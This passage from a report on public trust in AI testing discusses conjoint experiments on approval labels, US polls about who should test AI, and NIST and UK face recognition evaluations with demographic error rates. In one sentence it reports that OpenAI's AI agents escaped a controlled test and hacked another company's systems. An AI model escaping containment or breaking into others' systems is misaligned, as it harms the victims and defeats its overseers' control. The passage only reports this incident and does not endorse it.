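Conjoint experiments also make comparisons easy. They show people options whose features vary at random, and researchers use people's choices to estimate how much each feature matters. In a 2026 experiment with 3,002 participants, people favoured companies that carried out audits, but they valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. Somebody looking at a single product, however, usually sees one assurance from one body, as in Blösser and Weihrauch's main study, and may not consider who gave it.

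### Official approval compared with performance

Medical AI allows a more direct test of government's role, because a public regulator already decides which devices companies may sell. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a worrying rash, which an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person made six choices, each between two medical visits. The visits varied at random in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI was trained on, and whether it had approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic (a well-known American hospital group) or the local hospital.

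| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information on data | +11.9 |
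| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | +7.8 |

Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed much the same pattern. The FDA's approval had exactly the same effect as approval from the Mayo Clinic, a respected private institution.

Bracic and colleagues set approval and performance independently, so the approved systems in their experiment were no better on average than the unapproved ones. Approval still made people 11 points more likely to choose a visit, but performance had a larger effect. Judging by these averages, people would choose an unapproved system that was as good as a general practitioner over an approved one that was worse. This is encouraging for testers who publish detailed results, since it means ordinary people will use a clear performance figure when they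 have one. Bracic and colleagues note that patients in real clinics rarely get that information.

Participants did not prefer an AI system with no information about its training data to one trained mostly on data from wealthy white men. They may have assumed the worst about the missing information, as sceptical buyers do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, or they may not have seen why skewed data would matter for diagnosing a rash.

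Regulatory approval increased trust more in an experiment by Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They showed 340 American patients 16 pairs of information labels for a fictional smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Mentioning approval made patients 19.3 percentage points more likely to say they would trust a device. High rather than low performance added 16.6 points, oversight by a doctor or other health worker 15.5, and information on how the device improved on usual care 14.1. When patients were asked which device they would use, oversight had the largest effect and approval came fourth, at 13.3 points.

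The two studies don't necessarily disagree about how much approval matters relative to performance. The size of a performance effect depends on how far apart the best and worst options are, and Bracic and colleagues' options ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Participants in the rash experiment were also told when the device lacked approval, whereas some labels in Zhu and colleagues' experiment just left out the notice of approval.

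In another part of their study, Zhu and colleagues asked participants to rate labels one at a time. A notice of regulatory approval doubled the odds of stronger agreement that the label gave all the information they needed about the device. The notice adds only one fact, so some participants probably accepted approval in place of details they would otherwise have wanted. Whether that is sensible depends on how good the regulator is. The participants came from a registry of research volunteers and were unusually well educated, with 78% holding at least a bachelor's degree. Approval raised trust by 25 points among those with high health literacy but only 14 among those with low health literacy, so it may have less effect on the wider public.

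How much people care about performance probably also depends on what they stand to lose. In an experiment about trust in AI companies, technical performance mattered less than openness, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use of it.

### When more information lowers trust

People often ask for more detail than a label gives. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, participants who tried prototype labels for medical AI said that accuracy figures and large sample sizes increased their trust. One probably wouldn't trust a system that was less than 75% accurate. Others wanted to know what would happen to a patient after a false alarm or a missed case. This is the better question, because overall accuracy can be very misleading for rare conditions. If 2% of users have an irregular heartbeat, a watch that never raises an alarm is 98% accurate.

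More detail can also reduce trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions, run either by humans or with the help of AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency gains increased trust in government, although participants also felt that citizens had less control. Other descriptions presented one of three problems: that officials couldn't assess how the system reached its decisions, that the government would find it hard to go back to human staff, or that citizens couldn't challenge the results. These descriptions sharply reduced both trust and the sense of control.

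The experiment studied the effect of disclosing risks, not test results, but a frank report from a government tester could well reduce trust in a similar way. O'Neill would not count that as a failure if the risks were real. Wuttke and colleagues can't tell whether the drop in trust was justified, because their descriptions were not of real systems. A test report might also reduce trust less if it explained what the developer had fixed.

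An agency that wanted to maximize public trust in AI would therefore announce only passed tests and efficiency gains.

### Whether people notice how good the test is

Zhu and colleagues came closest to varying the quality of a test. Some of their labels reported internal validation and others external validation, which normally means testing the device on patients from outside the group whose data was used to build it. External validation is the stronger check, but it raised trust by only 2.8 points, about a seventh of the effect of regulatory approval. Whether the company would look for safety problems in advance or only react to them made no detectable difference to trust.

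"External validation" is a technical term, and patients who don't know it can't give it much weight, so it would be unfair to conclude that the public doesn't care about test quality. Telling patients that the developer had tested the device only on people much like those in its training data might have had a bigger effect.

None of these AI experiments told participants that a system had failed a test. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the unlabelled systems had just not received a label, and in the rash experiment, the systems without FDA approval might never have been submitted for it. The experiments therefore measure how much a pass raises trust but not how much a failure lowers it, and trust has to fall as well as rise to be calibrated.

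Some evidence on how bad test results affect trust comes from elections. American officials often recheck a sample of ballots after a vote. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues varied the features of such audits in experiments with 2,000 Americans. What an audit found affected voters' confidence much less than how officials conducted it, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors.

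The attention to procedure is good news for testers who can show that they are independent. The weak response to findings is more worrying, because a credible-looking tester could report moderate failures without much effect on trust. But elections differ from AI. Voters can reasonably ignore a small counting error because it rarely changes who wins, whereas each claimant whose handwritten letter the welfare software misreads may lose money.

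The lack of information about test quality matters most for the label experiments. Participants in *Beyond Black Boxes* read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met set criteria, and they had no reason to doubt it. Because they were reacting only to the claim that a check had taken place, a foundation that passed every applicant could use the same label and text and would presumably get the same rise in trust. These experiments are decent evidence that labels raise trust, but they can't distinguish informative labels from those that are only for show.

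The participants also gave their ratings within minutes, without using the systems or facing consequences such as a lost job interview or a wrong diagnosis. De Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that their label was new to participants and that they didn't check how people had understood it. A label's effect could grow as people come to recognise it, or shrink once they have seen it on a few bad products. Bracic and colleagues warn that choices in an online survey might not match real behaviour.

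### A design that would measure calibrated trust

An experiment on calibrated trust needs AI systems whose quality the researchers already know. Suppose participants identify rashes in 40 photographs with advice from software, and receive a small payment for each correct answer. The software is right nine times in ten for 70% of participants and six times in ten for the rest. Participants give their own answer first, then see the advice and can change their mind. Researchers can measure reliance by how often participants switch when the software disagrees with them. Participants earn less if their reliance is misplaced.

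Before they start, some participants learn that their software has passed or failed a test, while a comparison group hears nothing about testing. Some of those who get a result also learn how strict the test is. The strict and lax tests from the earlier worked example, which pass 20% and 90% of bad systems, would do. Participants who know the tests' pass rates, and know that 70% of systems are good, should reach the following beliefs:

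| Test | Chance the system is good after a pass | Chance the system is good after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 92% | 13% |
| Lax | 71% | 54% |

Calibrated participants would rely on the software much more after it passed the strict test, but hardly any more after it passed the lax one. If both passes raised reliance equally, people would be responding to the word "passed" and not to the quality of the test. Another group could see an official-looking badge that means only that the developer has paid a membership fee. If the badge raised reliance as much as a real pass, that would be strong evidence that performative labels work.

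The main result should be the gap between reliance on good software and reliance on bad software. Suppose participants follow 70% of the advice from both kinds under the lax test, but 75% of the good software's advice and 35% of the bad software's under the strict test. The gap is then zero for the lax test and 40 points for the strict one. If 70% of the advice comes from good software, average reliance is 70% under the lax test and 63% under the strict test, so researchers who surveyed only average trust would wrongly favor the lax test.

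Researchers could repeat the task over several weeks and tell participants after each session which of their answers were right. They could then measure how quickly people stop relying on bad software that passed the lax test, and whether those people trust the same tester's next pass less.

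## Surveys on who should test AI

In opinion polls, most people say they want somebody to test AI. Results differ on whether they want the government to do it, largely because pollsters ask the question in different ways. Nearly all the polls on testing come from the United States, and many date from 2026, when the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release.

### How many people want testing

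Some of the highest figures come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 American adults conducted on 18 and 19 June. 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring independent review of those systems before release. About 80% would let the federal government block the release of a risky system.

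Respondents could only support or oppose these ideas, because Verasight offered no "not sure" option. On three other questions in the survey that included one, between 33% and 56% of people chose it. So some of the 89% probably had no real view and chose the answer that sounded responsible.

Two other polls directly covered government testing, which none of Verasight's three proposals quite amounts to. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports a poll of 1,000 Americans, conducted with YouGov on 7 May 2026. In it, 82% of voters supported the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Five weeks later, 1,007 likely voters answered a similar question for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), and only 59% were in favour, with 23% against and 18% unsure.

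The AI Policy Institute described to respondents tests by government experts for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, then gave them one argument for the tests and one against. The argument against was that the tests could give the government too much influence over private companies and slow down American AI. This objection probably explains much of the gap between the two polls, although the samples and the exact proposals also differed. The 59% figure is more useful because any real testing programme would face the same objection in public debate.

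The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight questions about federal oversight from the same poll, and government testing had the lowest support. The highest, 78%, was for mandatory safety measures when the only alternative was no regulation. A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release got 71%, even though respondents heard objections to that as well. Voters seem to favor the government requiring tests somewhat more than running them. They preferred required government review to the current voluntary arrangement by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of voters under 35 chose required review.

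People also want tests for things that government testers mostly don't look at. The Institute for Family Studies found that 88% of respondents supported evaluating AI's effects on national security, which is CAISI's main concern, and 87% supported evaluating its effects on the wellbeing of children and families.

### Whom people trust to do it

Of the polls on who should test AI, a 2025 survey that Gallup ran with a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked the question most directly. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should.

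These shares add up to 157%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester. Between 20% and 48% must have chosen both independent experts and the government. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for private auditors, cites polling that found Americans prefer independent evaluation to direct government testing. Independent experts do rank first in Gallup's figures, but the figures don't show that people who want experts to test AI want to keep the government out.

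Gallup's wording also leaves open who counts as an independent expert, so some respondents might have included NIST scientists. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoided this problem by specifying experts outside both the government and the AI industry. Respondents to that October poll could choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. The outside experts still came first, with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration, with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% trusted none of the options.

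Fathom's *AI Governance* reports answers to a similar question, asked in spring 2026, about whom Americans trust to govern AI. Independent experts got 71%, tech companies 61%, federal agencies 51% and elected officials 37%. The top result supports Fathom's campaign for independent verification of AI, but other pollsters have found the same thing. Tech companies' second place is much harder to reconcile with other polls. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. "Tech companies" may have made Fathom's respondents think of familiar brands, but this is a guess.

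Fathom's 14-point gap between federal agencies and elected officials is more informative. Agency staff do the testing, so a poll about "the government" may understate trust in them if respondents think of politicians.

More people choose government when the survey doesn't offer independent experts as an answer. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they preferred standards that the government sets and checks or standards that companies set and check themselves. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and companies disagree about safety.

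| Poll | Question | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests (several answers) | 48% | 37% | 72% |
| Fathom | Whom people trust to govern AI | 51% (federal agencies) | 61% | 71% |
| Navigator Research | Whom people most trust to regulate AI (up to three answers) | 33% (new agency) | 21% | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on safety standards (one answer) | 62% | 24% | Not offered |
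| Verasight | Who should have the final say (one answer) | 49% | 15% | Not offered |

Verasight also asked about a dispute then going on between Anthropic and the US government over one new model. Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. The other 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation, which doesn't mean they had no opinion on who should judge AI safety in general. On the general question about the final say, a smaller share, 35%, were unsure.

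Many people have firmer views on whether to control AI than on who should do it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% of 1,330 respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but a third couldn't say whether federal or state governments should take the lead.

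For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 American adults through the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at six or higher. Asked which body they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Multinational partnerships and public-private partnerships were the most popular institutions, ahead of the US government and private firms.

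The RAND result is often cited in arguments about oversight, but it is weak evidence about who people want to test AI. Someone can want the government to inspect nuclear power stations without wanting it to run them. The list of options also left out independent experts, so respondents who would have picked them had to choose another answer. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, though some people who chose it may have distrusted every option.

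### How government can be popular and still come second

Most people support government testing when asked a yes-or-no question, but rank the government below independent experts when asked to compare possible testers. These results are compatible because someone can prefer government testing to no government testing and still prefer that independent experts do it.

Surveys of the same public can find 60% or 15% support for government testing of AI, depending on how they ask the question. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 45 would accept either the government or independent experts as testers but prefer the experts, 25 would accept only experts, 15 only the government, and 15 neither. If a pollster asks whether they support government testing, 60 say yes. If they can select every tester they find acceptable, 70 select experts and 60 select the government. If they can select only one,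 70 still select experts but only 15 select the government.

The choice of question could also explain why Blösser and Weihrauch's British participants, who each rated only one certifier, gave the government the highest ratings. On balance, the polls suggest that most Americans would accept a government tester, and that many would prefer one that resembled a group of independent experts.

### Party loyalty

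Americans' trust in their government depends heavily on which party runs it. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%.

Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows the same reversal on AI. The table gives the percentage of people with little or no confidence in each group. The 2026 figures come from 5,119 adults surveyed in February for Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

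| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government to regulate AI effectively** | | |
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| **Companies to develop and use AI responsibly** | | |
| All adults | 59% | 59% |
| Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one. If so, much of people's trust in a government tester has little to do with how well it tests. But a Democrat who believes the new administration has made agencies less independent would have a legitimate reason to trust them less, and these polls don't distinguish that judgement from party loyalty.

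Support for testing itself varies less. In the Institute for Family Studies poll, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters backed the White House's vetting proposal. On a question in the same poll that didn't mention the White House, the two groups supported safety evaluations about equally. The AI Policy Institute also found that more Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%) supported government testing, but that Democrats were slightly more likely to support government-led standards.

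Verasight ran a cleaner test of how a politician's name affects support, using a different AI policy. Half the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the rest read the same proposal from "a Senator". *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) reports that naming Sanders cut Republican support from 59% to 48%. Test results could well lose credibility in the same way if a president or minister announces them, so a testing agency that wants both parties to believe its findings should probably publish them itself.

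People can also want the government to control AI but disapprove of how it is handling it. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in an October poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

### Preferences in other countries

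The best international evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

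A focus on safety made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Having it developed by government authorities rather than technology firms added only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred the government, Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private authority where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

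Even the average lead of about 3 points may overstate how much people cared at first. The government's lead was 3 to 4 points larger in the second and third topics people saw than in the first, so its lead in the first was probably close to zero. People may have come to prefer the government as they thought about the choice, or grown tired and started relying on a simple rule.

The experiment was about who should write the rules, not who should do the testing, and it didn't include an independent body as an option. Its results are a reason not to assume that American attitudes towards government testers hold everywhere, but they can't show how Brazilians or Indians would feel about a public testing laboratory.

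### Whether trust in AI follows trust in government

Government testing could raise trust in AI if people who trust the tester extend that trust to the systems it passes. Surveys offer only indirect evidence on this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, using American data from 2023, that people who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing down AI or banning some of it, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and agreement that AI needs regulation.

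One study asked about a ban and the other about the vague idea that AI needs regulation. A ban gives the government a lot of power, so it makes sense that trust in government matters more for support of a ban. Vigers and Lall found that people who wanted to keep safety rules were less likely to trust AI to make fair decisions (30%) than people who wanted to develop it as fast as possible (56%). People may therefore want testing partly because they distrust AI, and strong demand for tests is not evidence that tests would increase their trust.

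Pew has more relevant figures, which show that as Republicans gained confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, they also came to trust AI companies more, while Democrats lost confidence in both. We would expect this if trust in a regulator spreads to the companies it regulates. But the effect would be weak among Democrats, whose lack of confidence rose by 20 points for the government and only 6 for companies. Alternatively, partisans may have come to see the AI industry as an ally of the Trump administration.

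### Polls from before and after testing began

No pollster appears to have measured trust in AI before and after a government testing programme to assess its effect, though some repeated polls happen to span CAISI's first agreements in 2024 or its expansion in May 2026.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a June survey of 3,152 adults, found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged from 2025, although the share who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI had risen from 60% to 68%.

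In a longer series that Gallup runs with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). These figures are weak evidence that the early testing agreements caused the fall or that the expanded programme caused the rise, because too much else happened. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

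Most people have probably never heard of CAISI. The AI Policy Institute used several sentences to explain what the centre was before asking whether Congress should give it a permanent basis in law; 64% said yes and 17% said no. A testing programme can hardly change the trust of people who don't know it exists, so a useful before-and-after poll would have to ask respondents whether they had heard of the tests and what they thought the results were.

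## Government tests of face recognition since 2000

NIST's face recognition tests began in 2000 and are among the longer-running government tests of AI. Developers have had time to respond to the results, and police forces and border agencies have had time to use or ignore them. More recently, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's public measurement institute, has tested the systems that British police use, and its work shows what can happen after a government tester finds a fault.

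### How NIST runs a test

A developer sends NIST its algorithm as compiled software, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. NIST's staff run it, without retraining or adjusting it, on photographs that the developer has never seen, mostly from police and immigration files. One large round, described in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018), relied mainly on 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST then works out each algorithm's error rates and publishes them under the developer's name.

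Developers agree to publication when they enter NIST's tests, so they cannot see their results and then ask NIST to withhold them, as some American health insurers did with their accreditor.

NIST's tests give exact figures, unlike the voluntary Energy Star label, but developers still take part. NIST described the participants in its 2018 rounds as a substantial majority of the industry. In October 2018, seven developers dropped out and nine joined. Developers may take part partly because they can enter prototypes, so a bad score needn't count against a product already on sale. But a buyer may then not get the version that earned the good score.

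### Two kinds of error

A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores at or above it counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of different people that count as matches. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photographs of the same person that do not. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second.

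Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but a police search compares one face with a whole database. For searches, NIST therefore counts how often the system returns a match for someone who isn't in the database (a false positive) and how often it fails to find someone who is (a false negative).

National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) includes figures for an algorithm made by the company Cognitec, which British police use. They work out as follows for 1,000 searches of each kind:

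| Threshold | People in the database whom the search misses | People not in the database for whom it returns a wrong face |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this algorithm finds 99.8% of people or that it never returned a wrong face in testing, but it did not do both at the same threshold.

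Large databases make false matches much harder to avoid. If the false match rate is one in a million, a stranger who picks up a phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it. At the same rate, a search of 12 million photographs makes 12 million comparisons and produces about 12 wrong faces on average. Limiting wrong faces to one search in 1,000 would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. This calculation assumes that every comparison is equally likely to produce a false match. Some developers have found ways to keep false positives roughly constant as the database grows, but with many systems they increase.

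Police often use no threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps 50, even if the person isn't in the database, and an officer has to decide whether any of them is a match.

### How much of the improvement testing caused

NIST (2020) reported very large gains in face recognition between 2013 and 2018, far exceeding those between 2010 and 2013. By 2018, at least 30 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013. Developers never saw the main test photographs, so they can't have achieved this by training on them.

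Recent scores are higher still. In February 2023, an algorithm from the French company Idemia found the right person 99.88% of the time in a test with 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, at a threshold that allows one false positive in 1,000 searches. These two figures don't establish a trend, since miss rates depend on the photographs, the size of the database and the threshold.

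Testing alone can't explain why progress sped up after 2013, because NIST was running tests both before and after that year. The bigger change was that developers adopted deep neural networks in those years. Public rankings may have helped the new methods spread by letting every developer see how far behind it was. To find out, researchers would need to compare the developers NIST tested with similar ones it didn't, and there are hardly any because most of the industry took part.

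### The 2019 report on demographic differences

In December 2019, NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of whether algorithms make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

In these tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on whose photographs developers use for training. In comparisons of two photographs,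 women had two to five times as many false positives as men.

A few developers, including Idemia, were exceptions and submitted search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, responded with an article headed "The Critics Were Wrong", which the Security Industry Association (2020) cited in its own paper on the results. The article's title also says that the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist, and NIST's data give that claim some support. But a buyer can't assume that its own algorithm is one of the best. Grother and colleagues refused to average across algorithms, which they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami, and told owners to find out how their own system performs.

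The critics had made mistakes too. Two studies often cited as proof of bias in face recognition had tested software that guesses a person's gender, which is a different task.

NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms figures on demographic differences since 2017, but large gaps were still widespread in 2019. Grother and colleagues said the likely reason was that developers enter NIST's tests mainly to reduce false negatives across the whole population. This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when one measure gets most of the attention. NIST said it planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates.

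The later headline scores for Idemia and NEC don't show whether that worked. They measure how often an algorithm misses people overall, so an algorithm's score could improve while its gap in false positives stayed the same.

### What happened to companies named in an audit

Academics have produced some of the best evidence that publishing results changes what developers do. In 2017, researchers audited software from three companies that guesses gender from photographs, and published the error rates with each company's name. The next year, Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs to test new versions of the three companies' software, as well as software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

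The three named companies had cut their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points. Amazon's software still had an overall error rate of 8.66%, and its rate for women with darker skin was 31.37%. The rates for Kairos's software were 6.60% and 22.50%.

All five companies could use neural networks, so the arrival of better technology doesn't easily explain the difference. This makes the comparison more useful than NIST's trend over time, but it covers only five companies, and nobody assigned them to the two groups at random. Amazon and Kairos had no score from 2017, so they may also have improved from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used and could have tuned their software to them. NIST avoids this problem by hiding its data.

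The audit may have worked partly because it was easy to understand. It covered three companies and found one embarrassing failure. NIST's 2019 study came with more than 1,200 pages of charts, which are much more useful to an engineer choosing an algorithm but probably put less pressure on any single developer.

### Rankings as advertising

Vendors clearly believe customers care about NIST's results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top performance in the latest search benchmark. ROC (2025) presented itself as the leading American vendor. Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy* reports that ROC came second among Western providers on average error and first at matching mugshots.

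NIST publishes so many categories that several companies can truthfully claim a first place. In the February 2023 round, Idemia, NEC and the Chinese companies CloudWalk and SenseTime each led at least one category. They report their most favourable facts, like the salesman in Milgrom's model. This does less damage here because NIST publishes everyone's results, so a careful buyer can look up the rest. NIST also states that naming a product doesn't mean endorsing it.

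The algorithm that ranks first in a NIST test may not be the best one for a customer's needs. NIST's 2019 study used no surveillance video or pictures from the internet, and Grother and colleagues advised system owners to test their algorithm on their own images.

### Testing live cameras for British police

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) of the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police were using. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and alerts officers to possible matches. In the summer of 2022, actors, extras and police cadets walked through the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later replayed the footage against its own watchlists so that the test wouldn't disturb the police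 operation.

At the software's default threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the passers-by who were on its watchlist. It raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 other passers-by when the watchlist held 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. An earlier version had recognised only 72% and raised a false alert for about one person in 1,000.

At thresholds of 0.58 and below, false alerts were more common, and significantly more Black participants had them than white or Asian participants. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 and called the system equitable at that level. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because only seven participants had a false alert at 0.6, so a difference between groups would have had to be extreme to reach statistical significance. If a system counts as fair whenever no significant difference appears, small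 tests are also easier to pass than large ones.

The recommendation was still specific enough for police to act on, and real deployments have produced few false alerts. POST, the British Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024-25 were correct. The Home Office, the interior ministry, tried the NEC software at the port of Holyhead with a threshold of 0.64, at which NPL had found no false alerts. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports no false alerts in the trial among about 7,500 faces. This is weak evidence because NPL's figures imply fewer than one false alert in a crowd that size even at a threshold of 0.6.

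Essex Police misused the same recommendation. The force said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally, but the recommendation was for NEC's software and Essex had bought Corsight's. Each company calculates similarity scores in its own way, so a threshold that is safe for NEC's software may not be safe for Corsight's. Essex's use of the test was performative because the test gave no evidence about the software the force had bought.

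### Test photographs and police photographs

In Essex, too, face recognition scored much lower on the street than in the laboratory. NPL tested Corsight's software on the London and Cardiff footage, and it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist. University of Cambridge researchers tested Essex's own system with paid actors, at the same threshold, and it recognised 50.7%. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports both figures. The cameras, the crowds and perhaps the software version differed, so the gap doesn't show that NPL made a mistake. But anyone deciding whether the cameras were worth having in Essex would have needed the lower figure.

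The force paused its deployments because the Cambridge work pointed to a possible bias in whom the system recognised. It worked with the supplier on the software, commissioned further research, and said in March 2026 that it was ready to start again.

The gap is probably at least as large for still photographs. In Mansfield's test, the NEC software ranked the right person first in every search. The test photographs were generally sharp and well framed, but police often have to search with a frame from a CCTV or doorbell camera. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports on a Scottish review which found that many of the custody photographs in the police databases were also too poor to use. Some of the failed searches must have been for people with no custody photograph, so the 2% match rate doesn't measure the algorithm's accuracy.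 Still, the laboratory score of 100% gave Scottish detectives little idea of what to expect.

### Bias in the national police database

Police across Britain run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the Cognitec algorithm used for these searches, and NPL found large differences between demographic groups. The table shows how often a search for someone who wasn't in the test database returned a wrong face.

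| Person in the photograph | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. This is correct at a threshold of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five, but false positives are far more common for everyone, including Black women. A ratio alone can make a safer setting look less fair, so readers also need the underlying rates.

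A false match usually harms somebody in the database who looks like the person in the CCTV picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if the people searched for had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong faces at the top of the list, although they were about 1% of those arrested. The true share is probably lower, because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the real one does not.

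### What police and regulators did with the findings

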